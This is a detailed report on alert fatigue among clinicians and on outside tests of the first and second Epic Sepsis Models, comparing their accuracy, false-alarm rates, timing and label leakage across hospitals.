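Few other studies can settle the question. *A systematic review of clinicians' acceptance and use of clinical decision support* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2025) identified 67 hospital studies that reported how long a system had been running. Almost half of the evaluations took place in the system's first six months. Only five papers covered more than one period, and none of those was designed to study change over time.

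### What clinicians say

Interviews can reveal reasons that don't appear in logs. In a 2026 study, Newton and colleagues interviewed 20 junior doctors from ten Australian hospitals. The doctors complained about alerts that were repetitive or irrelevant, or that arrived several at a time, but rarely about the number of alerts by itself. Ancker and colleagues found something similar in the New York data.

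Doctors' responses also depended on when an alert appeared. Those who had opened a chart for a particular purpose dismissed alerts about anything else, and one doctor described fatigue that came in waves when tasks piled up. The annual patient counts in the New York study would not have measured these temporary increases in workload.

Doctors also ignored alerts that they didn't see as their job. One doctor gave low priority to alerts sent to a whole team, reasoning that "it's everyone's job". Another was grateful for alerts about discharge medications, because the doctor would be personally liable for a mistake. Junior doctors learned some of these attitudes by watching colleagues click through alerts and complain. None of the three explanations accounts for this, because a new doctor can pick up the habit of dismissing alerts before seeing enough of them to be tired, bored or misled.

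Some interviews do support desensitization as an explanation. One doctor said that after an alert has appeared 20 times in a day, people stop noticing it, "regardless of whether it's in red or rainbow or purple". Another described becoming careful again after a mistake, then gradually less so.

One participant, a doctor, reported no fatigue at all because the hospital's alerts were so ineffective: "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there". This doctor would probably look badly fatigued in a log of overridden alerts. But the same doctor wanted a new alert for when all of a patient's blood tests were back, because keeping track of them took so much attention. Someone worn out by alerts in general would be unlikely to ask for another one. The doctor had decided the existing alerts were ineffective and no longer spent any effort on them, which looks much more like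 the cry wolf effect than fatigue.

Bad alerts can also make clinicians distrust good ones. One of the Australian doctors had become "suspicious of alerts in general". *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (Khan and Schnipper, 2026) reports similar distrust among 15 clinicians at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. After too many false alarms, the clinicians lost trust in the alerts and overrode most of them, whether or not they were appropriate.

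Clinicians there had an especially low opinion of sepsis alerts. One said of the sepsis flag, "I don't think I've ever caught new sepsis because of it." The clinicians also said they would tolerate false alarms for something as serious as sepsis, which makes their criticism more damaging. However, unhappy clinicians may have been more likely to volunteer, and only four of the about 444 people who were sent the first email answered it.

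Research on bedside monitoring has produced similar findings. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review that included 48 studies of alerting, describes several that linked frequent, unreliable alerts to weaker responses. In some cases, staff deliberately turned alarms off or avoided them.

### Causes and remedies

The cry wolf effect has the most support. It fits the New York data on repeats, the UCLA physicians' attention to whether the depression alert added anything, and much of what clinicians say in interviews. But the support is mostly indirect, because repeats are only a stand-in for useless alerts and the UCLA totals included both good and bad alerts. A proper test would change the share of false alerts while keeping the total number of alerts the same, then measure responses to the true ones.

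There is also reasonable evidence that overload reduces responses when several alerts appear together, and the warfarin study links overload to actual mistakes. The evidence that clinicians respond less to a single alert simply because it has been in use longer is weaker and comes mainly from the trial recruitment alert.

If overload is the problem, hospitals should show clinicians fewer alerts at once. Murad and colleagues suggest rationing alerts by having the software hold back low-priority ones when they might distract from more important ones. For desensitization, the usual remedies are to retire old alerts or change how they look, though the doctor who mentioned rainbow and purple would not expect a redesign to help for long. Redesign would do even less about distrust, because changing how an alert looks does not make it more accurate. To reduce distrust, hospitals need to make alerts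 correct more often and stop sending those that add no new information.

Ancker and colleagues recommend cutting repeat alerts for the same patient, which should reduce both overload and distrust. A hospital that tries this should first check which ones it is removing, because some will concern a vaccine or test that the patient still needs. Results may also be slow, because responses at UCLA took months to decline and trust could take at least as long to return.

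## How did the first Epic Sepsis Model perform when outside researchers tested it?

Clinicians have good reason to distrust sepsis alerts if the alerts are usually wrong or only tell them what they already know. Researchers have studied both problems most closely in version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model. It was much less accurate in most outside tests than Epic had reported, and it often flagged patients only after their doctors had started to act.

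### How version 1 worked

Version 1 was a penalized logistic regression. It multiplied each piece of information about a patient by a fixed weight, added up the results and converted the total into a probability. The penalty kept the weights small during training, so that the model relied less on chance patterns in the data. Bennett, Russell and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System*, list the inputs as demographic details, other illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and procedures. The output was a score from 0 to 100, which they describe as the model's estimate of the patient's probability of developing sepsis.

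Epic trained the model on 405,000 patient encounters at three health care organizations between 2013 and 2015, according to *Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA* (Schertz, Lenoir and colleagues, 2023). An encounter counted as sepsis if it had a diagnosis code for sepsis, the kind hospitals use for billing.

The software usually recalculated the score every 15 minutes. Epic suggested that hospitals set the alert threshold between 5 and 8 on a scale of 100. Most hospital patients never develop sepsis, so even an estimated risk of 6% can be above average.

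Epic's documentation listed an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. By 2021, 170 Epic customers were using it in hundreds of hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

### The 2021 Michigan study

The University of Michigan's health system had a license for version 1. Karandeep Singh, who chaired its machine learning committee, became curious about products whose vendors disclosed little about how well they worked, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. In 2021, Andrew Wong, Singh and colleagues published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019.

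The researchers counted a stay as sepsis if it met the CDC's surveillance criteria, or if it had a sepsis code together with two SIRS signs and one sign of organ dysfunction within six hours of each other. By this definition, 2,552 stays (7%) involved sepsis. Using scores from before the onset of sepsis, they found an AUROC of 0.63, well below the range Epic reported.

At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays (18% of the total). It missed 1,709 (67%) of the stays with sepsis. The other figures in the table were calculated by subtraction.

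| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Not flagged | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity was 33% (843/2,552), specificity was 83% (29,775/35,903), and positive predictive value was 12% (843/6,971). If clinicians checked each flagged patient only once, they would have to check about eight to find one with sepsis. Singh gives the same figure in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Healthcare Innovation gives 15 for what sounds like the same strategy, but the counts in the table support eight. If clinicians went back every time the score exceeded 6, and only sepsis that began within four hours counted, the number needed to evaluate would rise to 109.

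An alert is also of little use if the doctors have already acted. Of the 843 flagged patients with sepsis, 660 received antibiotics on time, which the researchers defined as before the onset of sepsis or within three hours afterward. An alert might have helped the other 183, who were about one in 38 of the 6,971 flagged patients. Over the 319 days of the study, the model flagged about 22 patients a day, including about four a week who had sepsis and received antibiotics late.

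Those 183 patients were 7% of everyone with sepsis, but about 21% of the patients treated late. Healthcare Innovation reports that 60% of the 1,709 patients whom the model missed still got timely antibiotics, which leaves about 684 who did not. The model therefore flagged 183 of about 867 patients treated late, though some news coverage made it sound as if it caught only 7% of them. By the same arithmetic, it flagged 39% of the patients treated on time. Obvious cases are probably easier for both doctors and software to catch, but patients whose sepsis isn't obvious need an alert most.

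Epic objected to the threshold of 6 in a statement that appears in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It said this low setting would suit a rapid response team wanting to "cast a wide net", and recommended a higher one for attending physicians and nurses. Epic also called the researchers' configuration hypothetical, said hospitals need to tune the model before using it, and counted the 183 patients as a benefit.

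Epic's argument about the 183 patients is reasonable, because sepsis is deadly enough that a hospital might accept 38 quick checks to find one patient whose antibiotics would otherwise be late. Its argument about the threshold is weaker, because the setting of 6 was within Epic's suggested range and Michigan's own operations committee had chosen it for alerts. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the model would have missed more than 67% of the cases, and its AUROC would still have been 0.63.

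### Billing codes and the more favorable studies

Singh thought the gap between the two sets of results came from how Epic had defined sepsis. Epic had identified cases by billing codes, which are unreliable because hospitals and departments bill differently. It had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict the cases clinicians had recognized, at the time they recognized them, although clinicians miss some cases. Singh criticized the definition as imprecise and not clinically meaningful, but did not accuse Epic of an error in its analysis.

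According to Contagion's *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Tool Raises Questions About Proprietary Tools*, Epic responded that the Michigan approach counted more patients as possibly septic and so produced more false positives. The company added that clinicians will recognize many septic patients without help, and that the model is for the harder cases. Neither point addresses the problem with billing codes.

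The two most favorable studies defined sepsis by diagnosis codes. Bennett and colleagues, one of whom worked for Epic, studied 8,206 stays at five Colorado hospitals in 2017. They found an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.62 for the early warning score the hospitals already used. At a threshold of 5, version 1 had a sensitivity of 66% and a PPV of 44%. MedCity News (2021) reported that Epic cited this study in its defense.

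Cull, Brevetta and colleagues (2023), in *Epic Sepsis Model Inpatient Predictive Analytic Tool*, reported even better results from 11,512 encounters at a large trauma center, with an AUROC of 0.834, sensitivity of 86% and PPV of 33.8%. They chose a threshold of 5 by analyzing the model's performance at their own hospital. Epic recommends this local tuning, but testing a threshold on data used to choose it can make the results look too good.

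Part of the difference in PPV comes from how common sepsis was. In the Colorado study, 18% of stays had a sepsis code, while 7% of the Michigan stays met that study's definition. If version 1 had kept its Colorado sensitivity and specificity in a population with Michigan's sepsis rate, its PPV would have fallen from 44% to about 20%, still higher than Michigan's 12%.

Timing may explain most of the remaining gap. A diagnosis code covers the whole stay and doesn't record when sepsis began, so a researcher who relies on codes can count a late alert as a success. In Colorado, version 1 reached the threshold a median of seven hours after clinicians first measured the patient's lactate, a test doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that hospital staff may already have noticed some of these patients. They also note that the model did not run in the emergency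 departments, which may account for some of the delay.

### Does the model predict what doctors already suspect?

Version 1 used orders for common antibiotics as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects an infection at 2 p.m. and orders antibiotics. The order raises the patient's score, which crosses the alert threshold at 2:15. At 3 p.m. the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A researcher who compares the time of the alert with the time the patient met the criteria will conclude that the model was 45 minutes early, but the doctor had acted before the alert appeared. Researchers call this label leakage because the model's inputs contain information about the outcome it is supposed to predict.

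To limit this problem, Schertz and colleagues measured timing from a point they called time zero, 15 minutes before a clinician first ordered antibiotics or a blood culture. They studied 60,507 admissions to five North Carolina hospitals from June 2019 to December 2020, identifying sepsis with the CDC's Adult Sepsis Event definition and a separate definition for sepsis from COVID-19.

Version 1 did well when the researchers ignored timing. At a threshold of 8, it flagged 85% of the patients with sepsis and 27% of those without, a better balance than SIRS, qSOFA or SOFA. Because under 3% of admissions involved sepsis, these rates still imply a PPV of only about 8%. But among patients who met the CDC definition of sepsis, version 1 had reached the threshold by time zero in only 19.7%, compared with 43.3% for the much simpler SIRS criteria. When it did reach the threshold, it did so a median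 of 68 minutes after time zero, compared with 7 minutes for SIRS.

The comparison may favor SIRS. Only one of the hospitals had an alert based on version 1, while the others had a SIRS alert in the emergency department. Some of those SIRS alerts may have prompted the orders that set time zero. Still, this wouldn't explain why version 1 so rarely flagged patients before their doctors acted.

Epic again criticized the study's threshold. A spokesperson said in *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds* (Becker's Hospital Review) that most customers set it several points lower, which would produce earlier alerts. The company also pointed out that version 1 was the most accurate of the scores in the study.

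A lower threshold would have made the alerts earlier, but hospitals would have had to accept more false ones. In the North Carolina data, lowering the threshold from 8 to 5 would have increased the share of patients without sepsis whom the model flagged from 27% to 47%. Epic had suggested a threshold from 5 to 8, but it said in 2021 that 6 was too low for most doctors and nurses, and later that 8 was too high.

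Timing was also a problem in emergency departments. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments*, examined 145,885 visits in Houston during 2023. Doctors and nurses there received an interruptive alert when they opened the chart of a patient with a score of at least 6. The alert appeared in 7,183 visits, and sepsis followed within six hours in 550 of them, a PPV of 7.6%. Another 1,703 had sepsis at some other point in the stay, and counting them raises the PPV to 31.4%. Half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after its onset, and the median lead time was zero.

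Ostermayer and colleagues report a sensitivity of 14.7% within six hours, but they left those 1,703 patients out of the sepsis cases. With all 5,433 cases included, the sensitivity is 10%. They also report 1,126 alerts in the six hours before sepsis, which doesn't match the figure of 550. Because the alert was live, it may have led doctors to order the blood cultures and antibiotics that were part of the study's definition of sepsis. The model still did much better than a simulated random alert, which had a PPV of 0.4%.

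The most direct test of whether version 1 relied on doctors' existing suspicion of sepsis was a Michigan study by Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. The researchers analyzed 77,582 stays from 2018 to 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. They treated the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians had recognized possible sepsis. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. They then evaluated the model three times, using a threshold of 6 for sensitivity and PPV.

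| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before both the criteria and the first such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The same model's measured performance at the same hospital therefore ranged from excellent to useless, depending on which scores the researchers counted. In the last row, the AUROC is slightly worse than chance. The PPV of 5% is about the same as the rate of sepsis among all stays, so a flagged patient was about as likely to have sepsis as any other patient.

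Of the four kinds of order, blood cultures affected the results most. The AUROC was 0.53 when the researchers used only scores from before a culture order, and 0.61 when they used only scores from before an order for fluids. Doctors often order cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspected that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion", as the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024) reports.

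Label leakage probably explains only part of the decline. The model also had less information early in a stay. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no data on doctors' orders, to see how much this mattered. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Version 1's fell from 0.62 to 0.47, so more than half of version 1's decline might have happened without leakage.

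The scoring method may also have made version 1 look worse. Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score before the cutoff. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours of admission, and most had an order before that. A patient without sepsis who never had one of these orders could accumulate scores for days, which gave the model many more chances to produce a high one. This would help explain why the AUROC fell below 0.5. The 0.47 may therefore understate how well the model could compare two patients at the same point in their stays, but the false alarms still count, since a real hospital would get those alerts too.

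Epic replied that other organizations had studied the same model in different workflows and found benefits for patients, according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. In 2021 Epic had already publicized a randomized trial in which the model's warnings led to faster antibiotics. An accuracy study can't rule out such a benefit, because even a doctor who already suspects sepsis may act sooner after a reminder.

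### Why results varied between hospitals

Patrick Lyons and colleagues (2023) tested version 1 on more than 800,000 encounters at nine networked hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggest that sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients, and that the model may be most useful at hospitals whose patients are less severely ill.

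Lyons and colleagues later supplied each hospital's AUROC for a meta-analysis. The values ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range. The two lowest, 0.54 and 0.56, came from the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis. At the other seven, sepsis rates ranged from 4.0% to 8.2% and AUROCs from 0.60 to 0.72, with no clear relationship between them. The link between higher sepsis rates and lower AUROCs therefore depends mostly on two hospitals, which may have differed from the rest in other ways.

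A model with fixed weights can also behave differently when the patients change. Piatek, in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, describes a jump in version 1's alerts at the start of the pandemic, even though the hospitals had fewer patients because they had canceled elective surgeries. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the model distinguished patients with sepsis from those without it about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19. If so, the model still ranked patients about as well as before, but a threshold that produced a tolerable number of alerts in 2019 could produce far too many in 2020.

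### The 2026 meta-analysis

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled outside tests of five Epic prediction models. For the sepsis model, it combined the 2021 Michigan study, Kamran and colleagues' study and the nine hospitals from Lyons and colleagues, totaling 922,754 hospital stays. The pooled AUROC was 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). This was lower than for Epic's models of readmission (0.70), death within a year (0.76) and deterioration in the hospital (0.79), and slightly higher than for its model of missed appointments (0.62).

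The average result does not reliably predict how version 1 would perform at any one hospital. Patel and colleagues found that 99.7% of the variation between results reflected real differences rather than chance. They recommend that hospitals run such models with the scores hidden from clinicians before using them in care.

The meta-analysis also counts some patients twice, because the two Michigan studies cover the same hospital and overlapping dates. This hardly affects the result, since a simple average of the AUROCs is about 0.65 with or without the later study. The choice of studies matters more, because the pooled figure omits the two most favorable results. Patel and colleagues excluded preprints, which ruled out the Colorado study. They also excluded studies that focused on the effects of using a model, which may be why the trauma center's AUROC of 0.834 is missing.

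The meta-analysis's estimate also depends on when the included scores were taken. It uses the AUROC of 0.62 that Kamran and colleagues found for scores from before patients met the sepsis criteria, rather than their 0.87 for whole stays or 0.47 for scores before treatment. An estimate that included scores from after treatment could have fallen within or above Epic's range, but it would be less relevant to a hospital that wants early warnings.

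In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, an Epic spokesperson responded that the studies mostly covered the company's first-generation models. The spokesperson also said that hospitals can adapt the current sepsis model to their own patients, and that an independent study had validated it at four health systems in 2026. All three sepsis studies in the meta-analysis did test version 1. But according to figures Dutta and colleagues obtained from Epic, more organizations were still running version 1 than version 2 in May 2025, so the older results were still relevant. For version 2, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 at four health systems, along with a low PPV and a high alert burden.

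## Did the second Epic Sepsis Model solve the false-alarm problem?

Version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model raises fewer false alarms than version 1 for each case it catches, but most of its alarms are still false. In the largest outside test, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged later developed sepsis. Much of the problem is that sepsis is rare among hospital patients, which software changes can't fix.

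### What Epic changed

Epic began work on version 2 in February 2021, four months before the Michigan team published its criticism of version 1, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). Epic said customers received the new model in August 2022, but Dutta and colleagues date the release to November.

Version 2 replaces version 1's weighted sum with gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient's pulse is above 100 and, if so, whether the white blood cell count is high. The training algorithm builds a small tree, then repeatedly adds another that corrects some of the remaining errors, and the score combines the results of all the trees. A fast pulse can therefore raise the score more when the white cell count is also high, whereas a simple weighted sum gives the pulse the same weight in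 every patient. Epic started with 900 candidate variables and ended up with 66 inputs, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026).

Epic also changed the definition of sepsis it uses to train the model. Version 1 used billing codes, and version 2 uses the Sepsis-3 definition, which relies on clinical data. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that Sepsis-3 didn't exist when it developed the first model. That fits version 1's training data, which ended in 2015, a year before Singer and colleagues published Sepsis-3. But Epic didn't release version 1 until 2018, two years after Sepsis-3 was published.

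In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Andrew Wong and colleagues write that version 1 probably performed poorly in part because it used antibiotics as an input, and that version 2 addressed earlier concerns about the model's methods. However, the inputs that Dutta and colleagues list for version 2 still include medications.

Hospitals can train version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model on their own patients' data or run a "global" version that Epic has already trained. At Mass General Brigham, Epic supplied the model's design, inputs and training settings. The hospital system's staff matched the inputs to their own records and trained the model on about 250,000 encounters from the first five months of 2023.

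Many hospitals haven't switched to version 2. In Epic's May 2025 count, version 1 was still much more widely used. By August, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 organizations were still using version 1, according to figures Epic gave Andrew Wong and colleagues. Version 2 may well have overtaken version 1 since then.

Epic said organizations using the new model had seen "more timely alerts and fewer false positives", according to *Accuracy of Epic’s sepsis model faces scrutiny* in Becker's Hospital Review. Outside researchers published their first large tests of that claim in 2026.

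### Four health systems

Several critics of version 1 took part in the largest test of version 2. Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh had worked on the 2021 Michigan study, and Patrick Lyons had led the nine-hospital study. They and their colleagues examined 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. All four institutions had trained version 2 on their own patients and were using it for live alerts.

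To compare the sites fairly, the researchers found the threshold at each one that would catch 60% of the patients with sepsis.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

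MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but a flag was more likely to be right in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

One hospital can't adopt another's alert threshold, because the same threshold can perform differently at each. Epic recommends a threshold of 25 as a starting point for evaluating version 2. At Michigan, that threshold would have caught fewer than 60% of sepsis cases. At the other three sites, it would have caught more, but with more false alarms.

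Version 2 beat version 1 at every site and every threshold. At 60% sensitivity, version 1's PPV ranged from 7% to 14%, so version 2 roughly halved the number of patients a clinician would have to check to find one with sepsis. The comparison slightly favors version 2, because version 1 ran silently while version 2's live alerts may have prompted some of the orders that define a sepsis case. Andrew Wong and colleagues checked for this and found that sepsis rates had stayed at their historical levels. Version 2 was also trained locally, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a better algorithm from that of a better fit to each hospital.

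This time, Epic's own figures were consistent with a hospital system's results. According to Dutta and colleagues, Epic reported an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88 for version 2, and a PPV of 14% to 20% at 60% sensitivity. Mass General Brigham's PPV at the same sensitivity was 20%. Based on Epic's figures, a hospital could have expected to check five to seven flagged patients for each true case.

### Does version 2 still follow the doctor?

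Kamran and colleagues found that version 1 did no better than chance at Michigan when they used only scores from before doctors had started to act. Andrew Wong and colleagues ran a similar check on version 2. For each patient with sepsis, they used only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, or before the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria, whichever came first. The AUROC fell by at most 0.03 at any site and stayed between 0.80 and 0.90. When the model flagged a patient before the doctor acted, the typical lead time ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours at Michigan across the four sites.

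This is the best evidence that version 2 improved on version 1 in a way that matters to clinicians. The results from Mass General Brigham are harder to interpret. Dutta and colleagues found that accuracy under Sepsis-3 did not fall when they dropped scores from after the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. But they had already left out scores from after the onset of sepsis, which they dated to the first culture or antibiotics, so few of these scores were left to drop.

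Excluding scores from after the first lactate order lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75, although Dutta and colleagues conclude that accuracy before clinical recognition had not significantly worsened. Some of version 2's accuracy may still come from doctors' suspicion of sepsis. The AUROC could also have fallen because this comparison included fewer healthy patients, who are easy to rule out. A summary measure of PPV across thresholds meanwhile rose from 0.24 to 0.38, which would make sense if sepsis was more common among the remaining patients.

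Epic advises disregarding version 2's scores in the first hour of a visit if the laboratory hasn't yet returned a complete blood count, because it found that they vary too much. Andrew Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 9.8% of the sepsis encounters at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan.

If those patients count as missed, the model's sensitivity at Michigan falls from 60% to 42%. No model could have given much warning about them, and many were probably so ill on arrival that clinicians didn't need a warning. But a hospital that expects version 2 to catch 60% of its sepsis cases could find that it catches fewer, especially if the hospital's laboratory is slow.

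The study's definition of sepsis also leaves out patients who never received cultures and antibiotics. If version 2 flagged a patient whose sepsis the doctors missed altogether, the researchers would have counted the alert as a false alarm. Nobody knows how often this happened, but it would have to be very common to change the overall result.

### Patients who are easy to rule out

Version 2's high AUROCs depend partly on which patients the researchers included. The 2021 Michigan study of version 1 covered people staying in the hospital. The newer studies also include emergency visits, many by people who are obviously not about to develop sepsis, such as those with a sprained ankle. A model can score well by ranking these patients below everyone else.

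At Mass General Brigham, the model's AUROC varied widely between patient groups. Of the 198,494 encounters there, 68% were emergency visits after which the patient went home. Under Sepsis-3, the AUROC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. It was 0.95 in the "less urgent" triage group, where 30 of 25,534 patients had sepsis, and 0.74 among those who needed immediate care, 18% of whom had sepsis.

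Dutta and colleagues explain that patients on wards and in intensive care resemble one another more than emergency department patients do. Many have abnormal vital signs or failing organs whether or not they have sepsis, so the model has more difficulty identifying those who do. The AUROC for predicting sepsis within eight hours from individual scores was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

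This probably helps explain the differences between the four health systems too. At Emory, 72% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan, where the model did worst. Andrew Wong and colleagues think version 2 is better at detecting infections patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that develops during a hospital stay, which tends to be more complicated.

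Age has a similar effect. Tuttle and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.86 across three Massachusetts hospitals, but 0.75 for patients over 69. Among patients without sepsis, the model at a threshold of 25 flagged about a third of those over 69 and fewer than 1% of those under 34. The older group made up a quarter of the encounters, but these rates imply that it received about 61% of the false flags. A doctor on a geriatric ward could therefore get many more false alarms from version 2 than the hospital's average suggests.

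The figures for admitted patients are the most relevant to doctors on general medical wards. Among patients admitted through Mass General Brigham's emergency departments, version 2 caught 69% of sepsis cases at the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity. It flagged 36% of patients at that threshold, and about one flag in five was correct.

### When the definition decides what is false

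Whether an alarm is false also depends on how sepsis is defined. A patient who gets antibiotics for a day, until tests rule out an infection, can count as a case under Sepsis-3. The CDC's Adult Sepsis Event requires longer treatment, so under that definition a flag on the same patient would be a false alarm.

Dutta and colleagues compared version 2's scores with three definitions of sepsis, using the same encounters for all three. The PPVs in the table come from thresholds that balance sensitivity and specificity.

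| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | Median time from arrival to onset | AUROC | PPV | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 (2.9%) | 4.1 hours | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 (1.2%) | 5.8 hours | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 (2.0%) | 1.7 hours | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

The AUROC was highest for SEP-1, the Medicare quality measure, even though Mass General Brigham had trained the model on Sepsis-3. Timing may be one reason. A patient meets the SEP-1 criteria only after showing abnormal vital signs or blood results and a failing organ, and by then the model has plenty of data. Under the Adult Sepsis Event definition, by contrast, onset typically came less than two hours after arrival.

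The PPV was still well below that for Sepsis-3, because fewer than half as many patients met the SEP-1 definition. A hospital that adopts version 2 to improve its SEP-1 results can expect to check about 15 flagged patients for each one who meets the SEP-1 definition.

The PPV of 11.4% for Sepsis-3 is lower than the 20% mentioned earlier because the threshold was lower. At a threshold of 9, version 2 caught 82% of cases but flagged more than a fifth of the patients who came in.

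### Why rare conditions produce false alarms

Tuttle and colleagues report the numbers needed to calculate how good a sepsis model would have to be. They tested the global form of version 2, without local training, in the Tufts Medicine system near Boston from mid-August to the end of October 2024. Clinicians could not see the scores. Sepsis occurred in 1,049 of 31,951 encounters (3.3%), leaving 30,902 without it. At a threshold of 25, the model had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6%.

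True flags: 1,049 × 0.62 ≈ 650

False flags: 30,902 × (1 − 0.876) ≈ 3,830

PPV = 650 / (650 + 3,830) ≈ 14.5%

The model falsely flagged only one in eight patients without sepsis. But there were 29 of those patients for every one with sepsis, so false flags outnumbered true ones by almost six to one. Across the three hospitals, that comes to about 58 flagged patients a day, of whom eight would develop sepsis.

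Suppose the hospitals wanted half of the flags to be true. With the same sensitivity, they could afford only 650 false flags.

Specificity needed = 1 − 650 / 30,902 ≈ 97.9%

Raising specificity from 87.6% to about 98% would mean eliminating five of every six false flags, and the model would also have to keep every true one. Catching more cases wouldn't be enough, because even if the model flagged all 1,049 patients with sepsis, the PPV would rise only to about 21% at the same specificity.

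Across the four health systems, the same calculation gives target specificities from about 96% in Oregon, where sepsis was most common, to 99% at MetroHealth, where it was rarest. Their actual specificities were 88% and 96%. MetroHealth's model flagged a much smaller share of patients without sepsis, but it still fell short because MetroHealth had many more of these patients for each one with sepsis.

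Raising the threshold might not be enough either. Dutta and colleagues found no threshold at which version 2's PPV exceeded 50%, even very high ones that few patients reached.

Half is an arbitrary target. Checking seven patients to find one case could be well worth it if each check takes a nurse two minutes, but not if each flag leads to blood tests and a dose of antibiotics the patient doesn't need.

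Local training might help somewhat. At about 60% sensitivity, the PPV was 14.5% for the global version at Tufts Medicine and 20% for the locally trained version at Mass General Brigham, which means checking about seven patients per sepsis case versus five. Both health systems are in the Boston area and had similar sepsis rates, but the two teams measured sepsis differently. Tuttle and colleagues describe their organ failure criterion as a two-point rise in qSOFA, the short bedside score, although the Sepsis-3 definition uses the full SOFA score. They also counted high scores as correct only in the eight hours before onset. A fair comparison would require running both versions on the same patients.

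### One patient, many alerts

The calculation above counts each hospital stay once, but a doctor can get several alerts during one stay. Suppose a patient's score crosses the threshold on Monday and again on Tuesday, and the doctor finds nothing wrong either time. On Thursday the score crosses it again at noon, and the patient develops sepsis at 4 p.m. An encounter-level evaluation counts this stay as one success, even though the doctor got two false alarms and one true one.

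Tuttle and colleagues scored the same model on the same patients at the encounter level and at the prediction level. The AUROC was 0.86 at the encounter level but 0.62 at the prediction level, and PPV fell from 14.5% to about 4%, or about 24 false alerts for every true one.

They argue that the encounter-level method overstates the model's performance. For each patient with sepsis, it used the highest score from the eight hours before onset, so the results left out any false alarms earlier in the stay. Clinicians could not choose that window because they did not yet know when or whether sepsis would start.

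For patients without sepsis, the method used the highest score from the whole stay, so a longer stay gave the model more chances to produce a false alarm. But the typical patient without sepsis left after 4.7 hours, while the typical patient with sepsis stayed for 6.8 days. The model therefore had little time to produce false alarms for most patients without sepsis.

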